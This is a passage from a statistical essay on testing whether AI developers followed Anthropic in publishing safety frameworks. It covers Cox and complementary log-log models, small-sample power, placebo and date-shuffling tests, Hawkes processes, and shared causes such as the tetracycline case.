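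A made-up split shows how much ties matter. Suppose that seven of the fifteen companies at risk in February 2025 were exposed to the leader and that five of those seven adopted, against two of the eight others. Breslow's method gives a hazard ratio of 2.9, which is just 5/7 divided by 2/8. The logit gives an odds ratio of 7.5. A third model, the complementary log-log, is the exact version of the Cox model for data grouped into periods:

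Chance of adopting, given no framework yet = 1 − e^(−e^(κₜ + βxᵢₜ))

It gives 4.4, from the same counts as the other two figures. According to Beck and colleagues, the logit and the complementary log-log are almost identical when an event's probability is below 25%, and very similar up to 50%. In this data, 71% of the exposed companies adopted in a single month, so the choice between them matters a great deal.

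For frameworks, the best main model is a complementary log-log model fitted to monthly rows. It allows for several adoptions in the same period, and its coefficient is directly comparable with a Cox hazard ratio. The Cox model may be easier for system cards, because developers release them on known days throughout the year.

### A three-firm example

Suppose three firms are at risk. Firms A and B are exposed to the leader, and C is not. A adopts first, C adopts second, and B never adopts. Let r be the hazard ratio, so that at any moment an exposed firm is r times as likely to adopt as an unexposed one.

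When A adopts, all three firms are at risk, with hazards in the proportions r, r and 1. The chance that the adopter is A is r/(2r + 1). When C adopts, only B and C remain, and the chance that the adopter is C is 1/(r + 1). The likelihood of the whole record is:

r/(2r + 1) × 1/(r + 1) = 1 / (2r + 3 + 1/r)

This is greatest when 2r + 1/r is smallest, at r = 1/√2, or 0.71. The best estimate is that exposure slightly reduced the chance of adopting, even though an exposed firm adopted first. Two of the three firms were exposed, so an exposed firm would have gone first two times in three by chance, and A's adoption is weak evidence of influence. C then adopted while B, which was exposed, did not. That had an even chance of happening if exposure made no difference, so it is stronger evidence against influence than A's adoption is for it.

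The estimate is also too imprecise to be of much use. The likelihood is 0.172 at r = 0.71 and 0.167 at r = 1, so having no effect (r = 1) fits the data almost as well as the estimate does. The usual 95% interval, which contains every value of r whose likelihood is not too far below the maximum, runs from 0.03 to 18.

### When no finite estimate exists

Now suppose that both exposed firms adopt first, and C adopts last or never. The likelihood becomes:

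r/(2r + 1) × r/(r + 1)

This rises with r and approaches 1/2 without reaching it. A larger hazard ratio always fits better, so there is no finite estimate.

| Hazard ratio r | Likelihood: A, then C; B never | Likelihood: A, then B; C last or never | Second record with Firth's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| 0.71 | 0.172 | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.115 |
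| 3.8 | 0.092 | 0.350 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.433 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.060 |

A Cox model can produce an infinite estimate, a problem known as monotone likelihood and the counterpart of separation in a logit. *Adjusted score functions for monotone likelihood in the Cox regression model* (2020) notes that it usually arises when every member of one category is censored. This could easily happen with safety frameworks. Suppose a researcher adds Alibaba and DeepSeek to the risk set and compares signatories of the Seoul commitments with non-signatories. If the variable marks every company that ever signed, all the adopters are signatories and the estimated hazard ratio is infinite. If it records signing by date, Magic counts as a non-signatory when it published its framework, and the estimate is finite but rests largely on that one company.

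Software does not always make the problem obvious. In a SAS example with a variable constructed to cause it, the program printed a coefficient of 17.04 with a standard error of 1,080, a hazard ratio of about 25 million and a p-value of 0.99. Someone who read only the p-value would conclude that the variable had no effect, when the fit kept improving however large the estimated effect became.

The most common remedy is a penalty that the statistician David Firth devised in 1993 to reduce bias in estimates from small samples. Heinze and Schemper (2001), in *A Solution to the Problem of Monotone Likelihood in Cox Regression*, adapted it to the Cox model. Instead of the log-likelihood, the researcher maximises the log-likelihood plus half the logarithm of the information, which measures how precisely the data determine β. In the three-firm example the information is:

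2r/(2r + 1)² + r/(r + 1)²

Each term is the hazard-weighted variance of exposure among the firms at risk when one of them adopted. As r grows, the modelled probability that each adopter is an exposed firm approaches one and the variance approaches zero, so the penalty stops the estimate from growing without limit. The penalised likelihood peaks at r = 3.8. For the first record, in which A adopted and then C, the estimate stays at 0.71 with the penalty.

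The estimate of 3.8 is finite but still very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to about 530. This is a profile interval, which follows the shape of the penalised likelihood instead of adding the same margin to each side of log r. Heinze and Schemper found that profile intervals were often preferable. In R, coxphf fits the penalised Cox regression and logistf fits the penalised logit. Both packages are listed on Medical University of Vienna's *firth correction* page.

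Another remedy is a weakly informative prior, which gives little weight to absurd values and is otherwise meant to have little influence on the estimate. Here it would be a normal distribution for log r, centred on zero (no effect). With a standard deviation of 1, the prior puts 95% of its weight on hazard ratios between 0.14 and 7, and the most probable value of r after the second record is 1.8. A standard deviation of 2 gives 3.7, and a standard deviation of 5 gives 14. With so few firms, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Firth's penalty doesn't avoid this, because it is mathematically equivalent to a prior determined by the structure of the model. A researcher should choose the prior before looking at the dates and also report the results under a tighter and a looser one.

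An exact test avoids estimating r. If exposure makes no difference, every ordering of the three firms is equally likely, and the chance that both exposed firms adopt before the unexposed one is 2/3 × 1/2, or one in three. No possible record of these three firms could therefore be statistically significant. With six firms, three of them exposed, the chance that all the exposed firms adopt first is one in twenty. With eleven firms, six of them exposed, it is one in 462, so a strong enough pattern among eleven followers could reach significance. When the exposed firms don't all adopt first, the researcher can shuffle the exposure labels among the firms many times and count how often the shuffled data contain a pattern at least as strong as the real one.

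Exact tests remain valid no matter how few firms there are, but they assume that the exposure labels are interchangeable. If the exposed firms are also the largest, a small p-value may reflect firm size rather than exposure.

### What eleven adoptions can detect

Before fitting anything, a researcher can work out how large an effect would have to be for the data to reveal it. The standard formula, due to Schoenfeld, gives the number of adoptions needed to detect a hazard ratio HR:

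d = (z₁ + z₂)² / (p(1 − p) × (log HR)²)

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. The share of organisations that are exposed is p. *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025), on the design of medical trials, correctly defines p as the proportion of subjects in one arm. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis power calculations* mistakenly describes it as the probability of the event.

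The power formula does not include the number of companies, so adding hold-outs to the risk set or dividing the record into shorter periods does not increase power unless it also adds adoptions.

With eleven adoptions and half of the companies exposed, (log HR)² must be at least 7.85 / (11 × 0.25), or 2.85, so the hazard ratio must be at least 5.4.

| True hazard ratio | Adoptions needed for 80% power | Power with 11 adoptions |
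|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 191 | 10% |
| 2 | 65 | 21% |
| 3 | 26 | 45% |
| 5.4 | 11 | 80% |

If exposure to Anthropic's move tripled a rival's chance of publishing, a test on eleven followers would miss the effect more often than not. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic had no influence. A significant result would also be misleading, because by the same approximation an estimate above 1 has to exceed 3.3 to be significant. Any such estimate would overstate a true ratio of 2 by more than half. An estimate of 2 would have a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 6.5, and this interval is more useful to a reader than whether the estimate is significant.

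Real data are less favourable than the formula assumes. If only two in eleven companies are exposed, the smallest detectable ratio rises from 5.4 to 8.9. Exposure may also be correlated with company size or other variables in the model. The CBU page gives an adjustment for this, which divides the required number of adoptions by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in exposure that the other variables explain. If R² is one half, eleven adoptions count as only five and a half, and the smallest detectable ratio rises from 5.4 to about 11.

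The formula is also optimistic when effects are large, because Schoenfeld derived it assuming no effect, as Yang, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes*. Their replacement formula requires about 58 adoptions to detect a ratio of 5.4 in a balanced randomised trial where everyone eventually adopts. They designed it to err towards larger samples, so the true requirement is probably between 11 and 58. They add that observational studies need still more data, because adjusting for differences between the groups makes the estimates less precise. The ratio of 5.4 is therefore a best-case figure for the framework record.

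Frameworks alone provide enough adoptions for one explanatory variable, or possibly two. Pooling several practices in one model adds adoptions but brings other problems.

### Estimating before a practice has finished spreading

Low power matters more because an early estimate often isn't a rough version of the final one, as Mallinson and Jansa found in their study of 83 state policies. They began each policy's series of models at around the fifth adopter, because with fewer adopters the estimates varied wildly and some models had separation. The explanatory variables included the share of neighbouring states with the policy, a state's ideological distance from earlier adopters, its income and population, and years since the first adoption. For a few policies with only a handful of adopters, the coefficient on neighbours was around −100, which looks like separation.

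Mallinson and Jansa expected the p-values to settle as adopters accumulated, as the coefficients did, but for some policies the p-values never settled. The neighbour effect was significant at some point for only 22 of the 83 policies. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it was not significant with 30 adopters, became significant, lost significance with 40, and was significant again with 48. The ideology effect for anti-hazing laws was significant only with 16 to 19 adopters. A study published at that point would have reported that ideology influenced the spread of these laws, which the full record doesn't support. Switching from the logit to the Cox model made little difference.

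Chance explains part of this instability, but the causes of adoption may also change as a practice spreads. Mallinson and Jansa describe a life course in which well-connected innovators move first, others then follow regional leaders, and the last adopters yield to general expectations. Carter and Signorino found a similar shift when they re-analysed how voluntary associations, such as the YMCA, spread across American states after the Civil War. They used pensions for Union veterans as a proxy for the war's influence. In the first decade after an association's founding, states with the largest pensions were 36 percentage points more likely to form a chapter than states with the smallest. Seven decades later they were 11 points less likely, probably because most high-pension states already had chapters. A model with a single fixed hazard ratio would have averaged these two effects.

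They test for such a shift by multiplying the variable of interest by t, t² and t³, adding the three products to the model, and checking whether the fit improves. Eleven adoptions are too few to estimate three extra coefficients. A cruder check is to compare the companies that followed in 2023 and 2024 with those that followed in February 2025, but the first group has only four companies.

The characteristics of early adopters are also weak predictors of where a practice ends up. Connor and Clauset tried to predict which of 170 policies that began in the states would become national law, using 40 variables that included the wealth, population and ideology of the early adopters. Their models were correct about 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. National law is a different outcome from further voluntary adoption, so this is only indirect evidence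 about frameworks, but it is a reason not to forecast their spread from the kind of company that published first.

Researchers can't refit a model of framework adoption step by step, as Mallinson and Jansa did for state policies, because the last seven companies published their frameworks in the same month. They could compare an estimate from the first five adopters with one from all twelve, but the five-company estimate would be based on only four followers.

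The eight hold-outs may never adopt, but the standard models assume that every censored company eventually would. Cure models drop this assumption and estimate both the hazard and the probability that a company will never adopt. Mallinson and Jansa think these models are most useful once adoption has clearly levelled off. The ten months without a new framework after February 2025 are weak evidence of levelling off, because a gap that long is not surprising with only eight companies left. If each had a 5% chance of adopting in any half-year, about two in three half-years would pass without an adoption. New legal duties could also push some of the hold-outs to publish, an effect that a model fitted to the voluntary period could not estimate.

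Mallinson and Jansa advise researchers to study practices throughout their spread, including AI policies, because studying only completed cases would favour practices that succeed. They recommend stating how far adoption had gone and limiting the conclusions to that stage. A model of framework adoption fitted to the record up to December 2025 would describe the first twelve adopters among twenty companies, nearly all of which had promised to adopt. Its estimates should not be applied to developers that made no promise.

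## Testing whether others followed a named actor

If a researcher picks a company as the leader because it adopted a practice first, later adoption by others is not evidence that they followed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, correctly write that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework and that eleven others have adopted similar ones since. That order doesn't show that the eleven followed Anthropic's example, because one company would have been first and the rest later even if none of them had paid attention to the others.

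The same error can occur in a statistical model. Suppose a researcher starts the record in January 2023, leaves out the time terms, and adds a variable that changes from 0 to 1 on the day Anthropic published. None of the other nineteen signatories of the Seoul commitments adopted before that day and eleven adopted after it, so the best-fitting hazard ratio is infinite. Any first mover would produce this result. If a rival had published before Anthropic, the researcher would have tested that rival's influence instead.

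In *Using Time Dependent Covariates and Time Dependent Coefficients in the Cox Model*, Therneau, Crowson and Atkinson (2026) trace a family of similar errors in medical statistics to breaking the rule that nothing in the model may depend on the future. They took data on patients with advanced lung cancer and, at each monthly visit, randomly labelled 5% of the patients as responding to treatment. A Cox model comparing "responders" with the rest still gave a hazard ratio of 1.9 and a p-value below 1 in 1,000. Patients who died early had fewer visits at which they could receive the label, so early deaths were concentrated among the "non-responders".

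A study of frameworks would repeat the mistake if it counted a company as exposed to Anthropic because its framework cites Anthropic's policy. Only a company with a published framework can be counted this way, so every company in the exposed group would have adopted a framework.

### Why a variable for the leader's move cancels

Adding time terms gets rid of the infinite estimate, but it also removes everything the model could have learned from the leader's move. Let L(t) be 0 before Anthropic publishes and 1 afterwards, and let γ be the effect of the move on every other company's hazard. The hazard of company *i* at time *t* is:

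h₀(t) × e^(γL(t)) × e^(βxᵢ)

When a company adopts, the Cox model gives the chance that it was company *i* rather than another company *j* still at risk:

h₀(t) e^(γL(t)) e^(βxᵢ) / (sum of h₀(t) e^(γL(t)) e^(βxⱼ)) = e^(βxᵢ) / (sum of e^(βxⱼ))

Both h₀(t) and e^(γL(t)) have the same value in every term, so they cancel. The likelihood is identical whether Anthropic's move tripled every hazard or did nothing. Therneau and colleagues compare the Cox model to a lottery held at each event, in which a subject's characteristics determine how many tickets it holds. If Anthropic's move triples everyone's tickets, each subject's chance of winning stays the same.

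The discrete-time models have the same problem. With a separate term κₜ for each month, a researcher can raise γ by any amount, lower every κₜ after September 2023 by the same amount, and get the same predictions. Software usually drops one of the redundant terms, and the coefficient it prints for the leader's move depends on which one it drops.

An apparent way around this comes from research on unemployment. Imbens's *Transition Models in a Non-Stationary Environment*, an article on spells of employment and unemployment, discusses models that measure time from when each person loses a job. Two people can then be in their sixth month without work at different dates, when the national unemployment rate differs, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of the national rate. A researcher could likewise measure time from each company's founding, so that some companies reached a given age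 before Anthropic's policy and others after it.

But that model would assume that, apart from Anthropic's move, a company's hazard depends on its age and not on the calendar date. Imbens considered such assumptions poor in economics, because business cycles, seasons and changes in the law affect everyone at once and are hard to describe with a formula. He recommended leaving the effect of calendar time unspecified, but then Anthropic's move cancels out of the model again. His advice clearly fits safety frameworks, since seven companies published theirs in the month of the Paris summit.

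### How soon others would follow by chance

Since the Cox model can't estimate the leader's total effect, claims that the leader deserves credit tend to rest on how soon the others followed. To judge these claims, a researcher needs to know how soon the others would have adopted the practice anyway. The null hypothesis is that there is no diffusion, meaning one firm's adoption doesn't change the others' hazards.

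Take three firms that ignore one another, each of which adopts a practice after 12 months on average, at a constant rate of 1/12 a month. Once one of them has adopted, the other two have a combined rate of 2/12, or 1/6 a month. Over three months this comes to 0.5, and the chance that at least one of them adopts in that time is:

1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.39

So in about two cases out of five, at least one other firm would adopt the practice within three months of the first mover, even though no firm influenced another.

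The figure depends heavily on how many firms could have followed. It is 71% with five firms remaining and 99% with nineteen, but only 22% for any one firm picked in advance. A leader can therefore claim a follower much more easily by pointing to whichever rival moved next than by naming the rival beforehand.

Assuming a constant rate also favours the claim that other firms followed the leader. If each of the three firms instead adopted on a random day within the same 12-month period, there would be a 58% chance of a second adoption within three months of the first.

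### Anthropic's claim against the null case

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". Its main evidence was that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own standards soon afterward, 90 and 241 days later under the publication rule.

The last column of the table gives the chance that two independent rivals, with no influence from Anthropic, would have published at least as quickly as the real ones did, one within 90 days and the other within 241.

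| Mean wait for each rival without Anthropic | At least one publishes within 90 days | Both at least as quick as in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 42% |
| 12 months | 39% | 16% |
| 24 months | 22% | 5% |
| 36 months | 15% | 2% |
| 60 months | 9% | 1% |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The half-yearly hazard among the Seoul signatories was about 10% in 2023 and 2024, which corresponds to a mean wait of 57 months, and 47% in early 2025, which corresponds to less than 10 months. Neither rate measures what would have happened without Anthropic, because its policy was already public for almost all of that time. An average over twenty signatories probably also understates how quickly OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have moved, since they were building some of the most capable models. Only 37 days after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI said it was developing a Preparedness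 Framework. If that work had begun before September, OpenAI belongs near the top of the table.

Anthropic also named its followers after they had published. If each of the nineteen other signatories had a mean wait of 57 months, the chance that at least one would publish within 90 days was about 63%. If Meta or Microsoft had published quickly instead, Anthropic could have named that company. The objection is limited, though, because anyone listing Anthropic's closest rivals in September 2023 would have started with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

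Others have made stronger and weaker versions of the claim. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but they don't name the companies. Adoption dates can't test this claim because it is about what the documents contain. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, repeats Anthropic's account that it got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks. But he also sets out an argument for giving up the old policy, which is that "No one followed" even though Anthropic went first so that others would.

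These two statements can both be true if they concern different practices. Several companies published frameworks after Anthropic did, and METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. The argument that nobody followed makes sense only if following means being willing to accept the losses from stopping. The documents' dates are evidence only about publication, not about that willingness.

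### Differences in exposure

The leader's move doesn't cancel if some companies were more exposed to it than others. Let Eᵢ be company *i*'s exposure to Anthropic. Replacing γL(t) with γL(t)Eᵢ makes the term e^(γEᵢ) differ between companies, so it stays in the likelihood.

The resulting estimate compares more exposed companies with less exposed ones, so it misses any effect they share. If Anthropic's move tripled the hazard of its close competitors and doubled everyone else's, the estimated hazard ratio would be 1.5. If it tripled every company's hazard, the estimated ratio would be 1, the same as if the move had no effect.

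Researchers who study American states have usually measured exposure by shared borders. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* suggests that the right measure can change over time. Across more than 700 policies over seven decades, the best predictor of adoption from 1950 to 2000 was whether nearby states had already adopted the policy. Since 2000, political alignment has been a better predictor than proximity. For AI developers, a researcher might measure exposure by the overlap between two companies' business customers, the number of staff who had moved between them, or whether both belong to the same industry body.

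The test needs one of these measures for every company in the risk set, dated before 19 September 2023. Data on staff moves are probably the easiest to collect, because many people publish their job histories, while private firms rarely publish lists of their customers.

Even a perfect measure would leave the harder problem of separating influence from similarity. The companies that compete most directly with Anthropic also build the most similar models, so they have the same reasons to write a framework. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, discuss this problem for social networks, where people tend to form ties with others like themselves (homophily). They point out that anyone who estimates how much of a correlation comes from influence and how much from homophily is assuming that the two can be distinguished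 in the data, and that there are long-standing reasons to doubt this. They also cite education research in which parents can appear to influence how far their children go in school when the wider community is affecting the result.

Controlling for the capability of each company's models would be difficult. Eleven adoptions are enough to estimate the effects of only one or two explanatory variables, and in this group a company's capability and its rivalry with Anthropic may be almost the same variable.

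### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a date on which the leader did nothing. The researcher repeats the analysis for many such dates, each time as if the leader had acted then, and checks whether the fake dates produce effects as large as the real one. If they often do, the real result is weak evidence of influence. The test needs a long period in which companies were already adopting and the leader had not yet acted.

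There is no such stretch when the named actor moved first. No placebo date before 19 September 2023 has a follower within 90 days, so the real date looks special for a trivial reason. The only alternative is to use later dates. Between Anthropic's publication and autumn 2025, a new framework appeared within 90 days of roughly half of all dates, so having one follower in that time is unremarkable. But these later dates aren't true placebos, because Anthropic's policy was still on the web and may still have been influencing companies.

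A placebo test, which treats another company as the leader, is more revealing. Google DeepMind published on 17 May 2024. Magic published within the next eleven weeks, as did Naver by Zhu's dating, so Google DeepMind had two followers in less time than Anthropic took to get one. If quick followers were enough to earn credit, Google DeepMind would have a better claim than Anthropic.

The most practical placebo here may be a practice that Anthropic's policy could not plausibly have prompted. A researcher could count how many documents OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on unrelated policy questions in the months before and after September 2023. If both companies published much more of everything that autumn, a framework from either one would be less surprising. The test needs only a dated list of each company's publications, but the researcher would have to decide what counts as unrelated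 before looking at it.

### Shuffling the dates

In *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian devised a test for large online networks. They examined whether users of the photo-sharing site Flickr were more likely to start using a tag when more of their friends already used it. They fitted a logit model with a coefficient, α, for this relationship. They then randomly swapped the dates of first use among the people who had used the tag, leaving the network and the set of people who had used it unchanged, and estimated α again.

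If friends only share tastes, the network will help predict who uses a tag but not when they start, so α should barely change when the dates are shuffled. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues proved that, given enough users, the test rules out influence in such cases with high probability. On Flickr, friends' tagging was considerably correlated, but the test gave no evidence that influence caused the correlation. *Cultural Diffusion and Trends in Facebook Photographs* (2017) applied the same test to the content of people's photographs. Mean α was 0.413 with the real dates and 0.371 with shuffled ones. The drop was statistically significant, but about nine-tenths of the correlation remained when the order of events was random.

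The shuffle test can't detect following if every company watches every other. The fifth company to adopt then has four earlier adopters to follow, whichever company it is, so every shuffle gives the same α, as in the cancellation problem. The researcher therefore has to specify which companies had a particular link to the leader, and the result depends on that choice.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first two companies to publish after Anthropic. The table shows how often the first two followers would both come from the exposed group if the order were random. One column gives the result of shuffling the dates among the eleven followers, as Anagnostopoulos and colleagues do. The other column also includes the eight signatories without a framework in the shuffle, since an exposed company might not have published one.

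| Companies treated as exposed | Eleven followers | All nineteen at risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Those two plus Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | 18% | 5.8% |

The wider group consists of the companies besides Anthropic that sent safety policies to the UK government in October 2023. The result is significant at the 5% level only with the narrow group. Anyone choosing between the groups today already knows the adoption dates, so the narrow group's small p-value is weak evidence.

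OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also have been quicker for their own reasons. Seven of the eleven followers published in the same month, so the order contains little information about most of them. The test also ignores the length of the gaps, so the p-value would be the same whether OpenAI took 90 days or 900, provided it still came second.

### Self-exciting models

A model that does use the gaps is the Hawkes process, which researchers first applied to events that come in bursts, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. *Universal Components of Real-world Diffusion Dynamics based on Point Processes* (2017) explains that such a model divides events into background events, which happen on their own, and triggered events, which earlier events set off. In a version for companies that each adopt once, the rate at which company *i* adopts is:

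λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + sum over earlier adopters *j* of αⱼᵢ e^(−ω(t − tⱼ))

Here μᵢ is the company's background rate, αⱼᵢ is how much its rate jumps when company *j* adopts, and ω is how quickly the jump fades. Once the company adopts, its rate drops to zero.

The model can give the probability that the leader triggered a particular adoption, which is the leader's share of the follower's rate on the day it adopted. Suppose that Anthropic's move immediately tripled each rival's rate and that the increase then faded by half over a fixed period. If OpenAI had no effect on Google DeepMind, the probabilities are:

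| Time for the increase to halve | Anthropic triggered OpenAI's framework | Anthropic triggered Google DeepMind's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 1% |
| 3 months | 50% | 24% |
| 12 months | 63% | 56% |

The answer depends mostly on how long Anthropic's influence lasted. A researcher can't estimate that from eleven adoptions in five calendar months and would have to assume a value.

Assuming the wrong rate of fading can make the Hawkes test unreliable. Soni, Ramirez and Eisenstein (2018), in *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers*, simulated sequences of 5,000 events on a real Twitter network, some with influence and some without. With complete data and the correct rate, the Hawkes test detected influence better than the shuffle test did. When they assumed that influence faded more slowly than it did, the Hawkes test often found influence in sequences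 that had none. It also gave many false positives when they removed the beginning and end of each sequence.

The record of frameworks has similar gaps. It begins with the first published document, although some companies had internal arrangements earlier, and it ends before the remaining companies have decided whether to adopt one.

Soni and colleagues proposed an alternative that performed better in these simulations. They train two models to predict who will act next, give only one of them data on earlier actions by each actor's neighbours, and compare their predictions on data not used in training. They applied the method to 1,022 bills in the US House of Representatives, treating members as neighbours if they shared a major campaign donor. The model that used these links was significantly better at predicting who would co-sponsor a bill next.

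A typical bill had about eight events, fewer than the eleven adoptions that followed Anthropic's. But the bill study had data on more than a thousand bills, whereas only a few AI safety practices have usable dates. The study also warns that better prediction doesn't show that changing one actor's behaviour would change what the others do.

### How far the dates should move a belief

None of these tests is likely to give a clear yes or no for frameworks, so a more useful question is how much the evidence should change someone's mind. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the leader had influence by its probability if the leader had none.

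In the example of three firms, suppose the leader's move triples the other two firms' combined adoption rate, from 1/6 to 1/2 a month. The chance that at least one of them adopts within three months is then 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, compared with 39% without influence. If at least one does, the likelihood ratio in favor of influence is 1.97. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who started at even odds would move to 1.97 to 1, or a probability of 66%, and someone who started at a probability of 20% would move to 33%.

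Stronger influence wouldn't make the test much more informative. Even if the leader's move made the others certain to follow within three months, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.5, because a quick follower is so common even without influence. A 50% prior belief in influence would rise to 72%.

Exact dates give more information than knowing only that somebody followed within three months. If a rival would wait *m* days on average without influence, and actually follows after *t* days, the likelihood ratio for a tripled rate over an unchanged one is 3e^(−2t/m). For OpenAI and Google DeepMind together, the ratio is 9e^(−662/m), since their gaps add up to 331 days.

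| Mean wait for each rival without Anthropic | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.24 | 19% |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 60% |
| 24 months | 3.6 | 78% |
| 36 months | 4.9 | 83% |
| 60 months | 6.3 | 86% |

In the top row, the dates are evidence against influence of this size. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have taken six months on average to publish alone, Anthropic tripling their rate would have cut that average to two months, and both took longer than two months. In the bottom row, the same dates are fairly strong evidence for influence of this size. People who agree on the dates could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how soon the two companies would have acted alone.

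The coding rule matters about as much. With a mean wait of 12 months, counting only finished versions lengthens the gaps to 241 and 574 days and lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 0.10. Counting any published statement on managing risk shortens the gaps to 37 and 38 days and raises the ratio to 6, but the statements counted under this looser rule were both companies' responses to a request from the British government.

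The starting belief needs reasons as well. Anthropic says it hoped from the beginning to set off a "race to the top", in which its policy would encourage others to publish similar ones. That intention would make it somewhat more likely that others followed, but Anthropic described it more than two years later, when it already knew who had published.

All of these ratios compare a tripled rate with an unchanged one, and we can't tell from the dates what caused the tripling. If an outside event had made both companies three times as likely to publish over the same months, we would expect exactly the same gaps, so the likelihood ratio between that explanation and Anthropic's influence is 1.

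## Common shocks and other shared causes

The dates of the safety frameworks fit an outside event as well as they fit Anthropic's influence, so a researcher has to find out what else could have led several companies to adopt them at about the same time. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) repeats the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower starts, each reacting to the rain and not to the others.

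### How adoptions cluster without influence

A common shock, such as rain, is an event that pushes many people or organisations to act at about the same time. Shalizi and Thomas use the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, or both may have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Restraining the first friend would tend to keep the second on the bridge if the second was copying, but would make no difference to the second if the bridge was collapsing.

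A shared adviser has a similar effect but is harder to spot, because organisations act on the same advice at different speeds. Suppose a research group recommends a policy to three companies, which publish it two, five and eight months later. The first company looks like a leader with two followers, even though the other two would have published on the same dates if it had ignored the advice.

Similarity can also look like influence. Suppose half of all companies adopt a practice at a rate of 10% a month and the other half at 1% a month. An outsider can't see which kind a company is, but companies of the same kind tend to compete, hire from each other and join the same industry bodies. Now suppose two linked companies are of the same kind and never influence each other. If one adopts in the first month and the other doesn't, the other's chance of adopting in the second month is 9.1%. If neither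 adopts in the first month, that chance is only 5.1%. The first company's adoption appears to raise the second's hazard by a factor of 1.8, but it only shows that both are probably of the quick kind.

Shalizi and Thomas proved that when an unmeasured trait affects both who is linked to whom and who adopts, the data can't separate influence from similarity, even if every relationship is linear. A researcher can get around this by measuring every trait that drives adoption, or every trait that drives the links. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who both gain weight because of their injuries. It notes that collecting enough data to rule out such causes is very expensive and usually impossible. A researcher could learn a good deal about each AI developer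 because there are so few, but a model of eleven adoptions can include only one or two of those measurements.

The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty in 1993, which he called the reflection problem. Let yᵢ be how much effort company *i* puts into a safety policy, m the average effort in its group, zᵢ the capability of its own models, and z̄ the average capability in the group:

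yᵢ = a + βm + γz̄ + ηzᵢ

Here β is the influence of the other companies' effort. The γ term covers anything that comes with belonging to a capable group, such as more attention from regulators. Averaging the equation over the group gives:

m = (a + (γ + η)z̄) / (1 − β)

The group's average effort is therefore fixed by its average capability. Putting this back into the original equation gives:

yᵢ = a/(1 − β) + ((βη + γ)/(1 − β)) z̄ + ηzᵢ

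The data can show that η is 1 and that the coefficient on z̄ is 1. Those values fit equally well with both β = 0.5 and γ = 0, where persuading one company to do more would lead others to do more, and β = 0 and γ = 1, where no company influences another. Adoption dates help a little in telling these cases apart, because a company can respond only to a framework that already exists, but they help less when seven companies publish within about two weeks.

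Companies can adopt a practice in a sequence that looks like influence even without a shared event or adviser. In 2008 Volden, Ting and Carpenter built a formal model of governments that try out policies without knowing how well they work. In one version each government learns only from its own trials, and in the other it learns from its neighbours' trials as well. Much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion could arise in the first version, where governments don't learn from each other.

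Something similar could happen with frameworks. Suppose five developers' models gain one point a month on a test of dangerous abilities, and each developer publishes a framework when its own model reaches 50. If the models start at 47, 44, 42, 41 and 33, the developers publish in months 3, 6, 8, 9 and 17. The dates would look like those of a leader, three prompt followers and a straggler, although none of the five looked at what the others were doing.

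### Doctors, tetracycline and drug advertising

The best-known case of mistaking a shared cause for influence is a study of how doctors adopted the antibiotic tetracycline, which the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel traced the drug's adoption in four small Illinois cities. Their team interviewed 228 doctors, asked each to name up to three colleagues he turned to for advice and up to three with whom he discussed medical practice, and used prescription records to find when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. They concluded that its use had spread from doctor to doctor. The study became a standard example of social contagion, meaning influence that passes between people who know or watch each other.

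Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, used the same data to compare two kinds of contagion. Doctors might have settled their doubts by talking to colleagues, or they might have done what seemed proper for someone in their position. He found that contagion was not the main force behind the drug's spread. Two further reanalyses found effects that depended on the choice of model or were not statistically significant. None of these studies included the drug companies' marketing.

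Van den Bulte and Lilien first noted that tetracycline was a new member of a familiar family of drugs, with fewer side effects than its rivals and the same price. Doctors could try it on one patient and see the result within days, so they had little need for a colleague's opinion. Lederle, meanwhile, sent every doctor in the country 105 mailings in the first year and bought 26 advertisements in the leading American medical journal. Among doctors for whom tetracycline was the new drug they had adopted most recently, 57% said a drug company's sales representative had first influenced them, and only 7% named a colleague.

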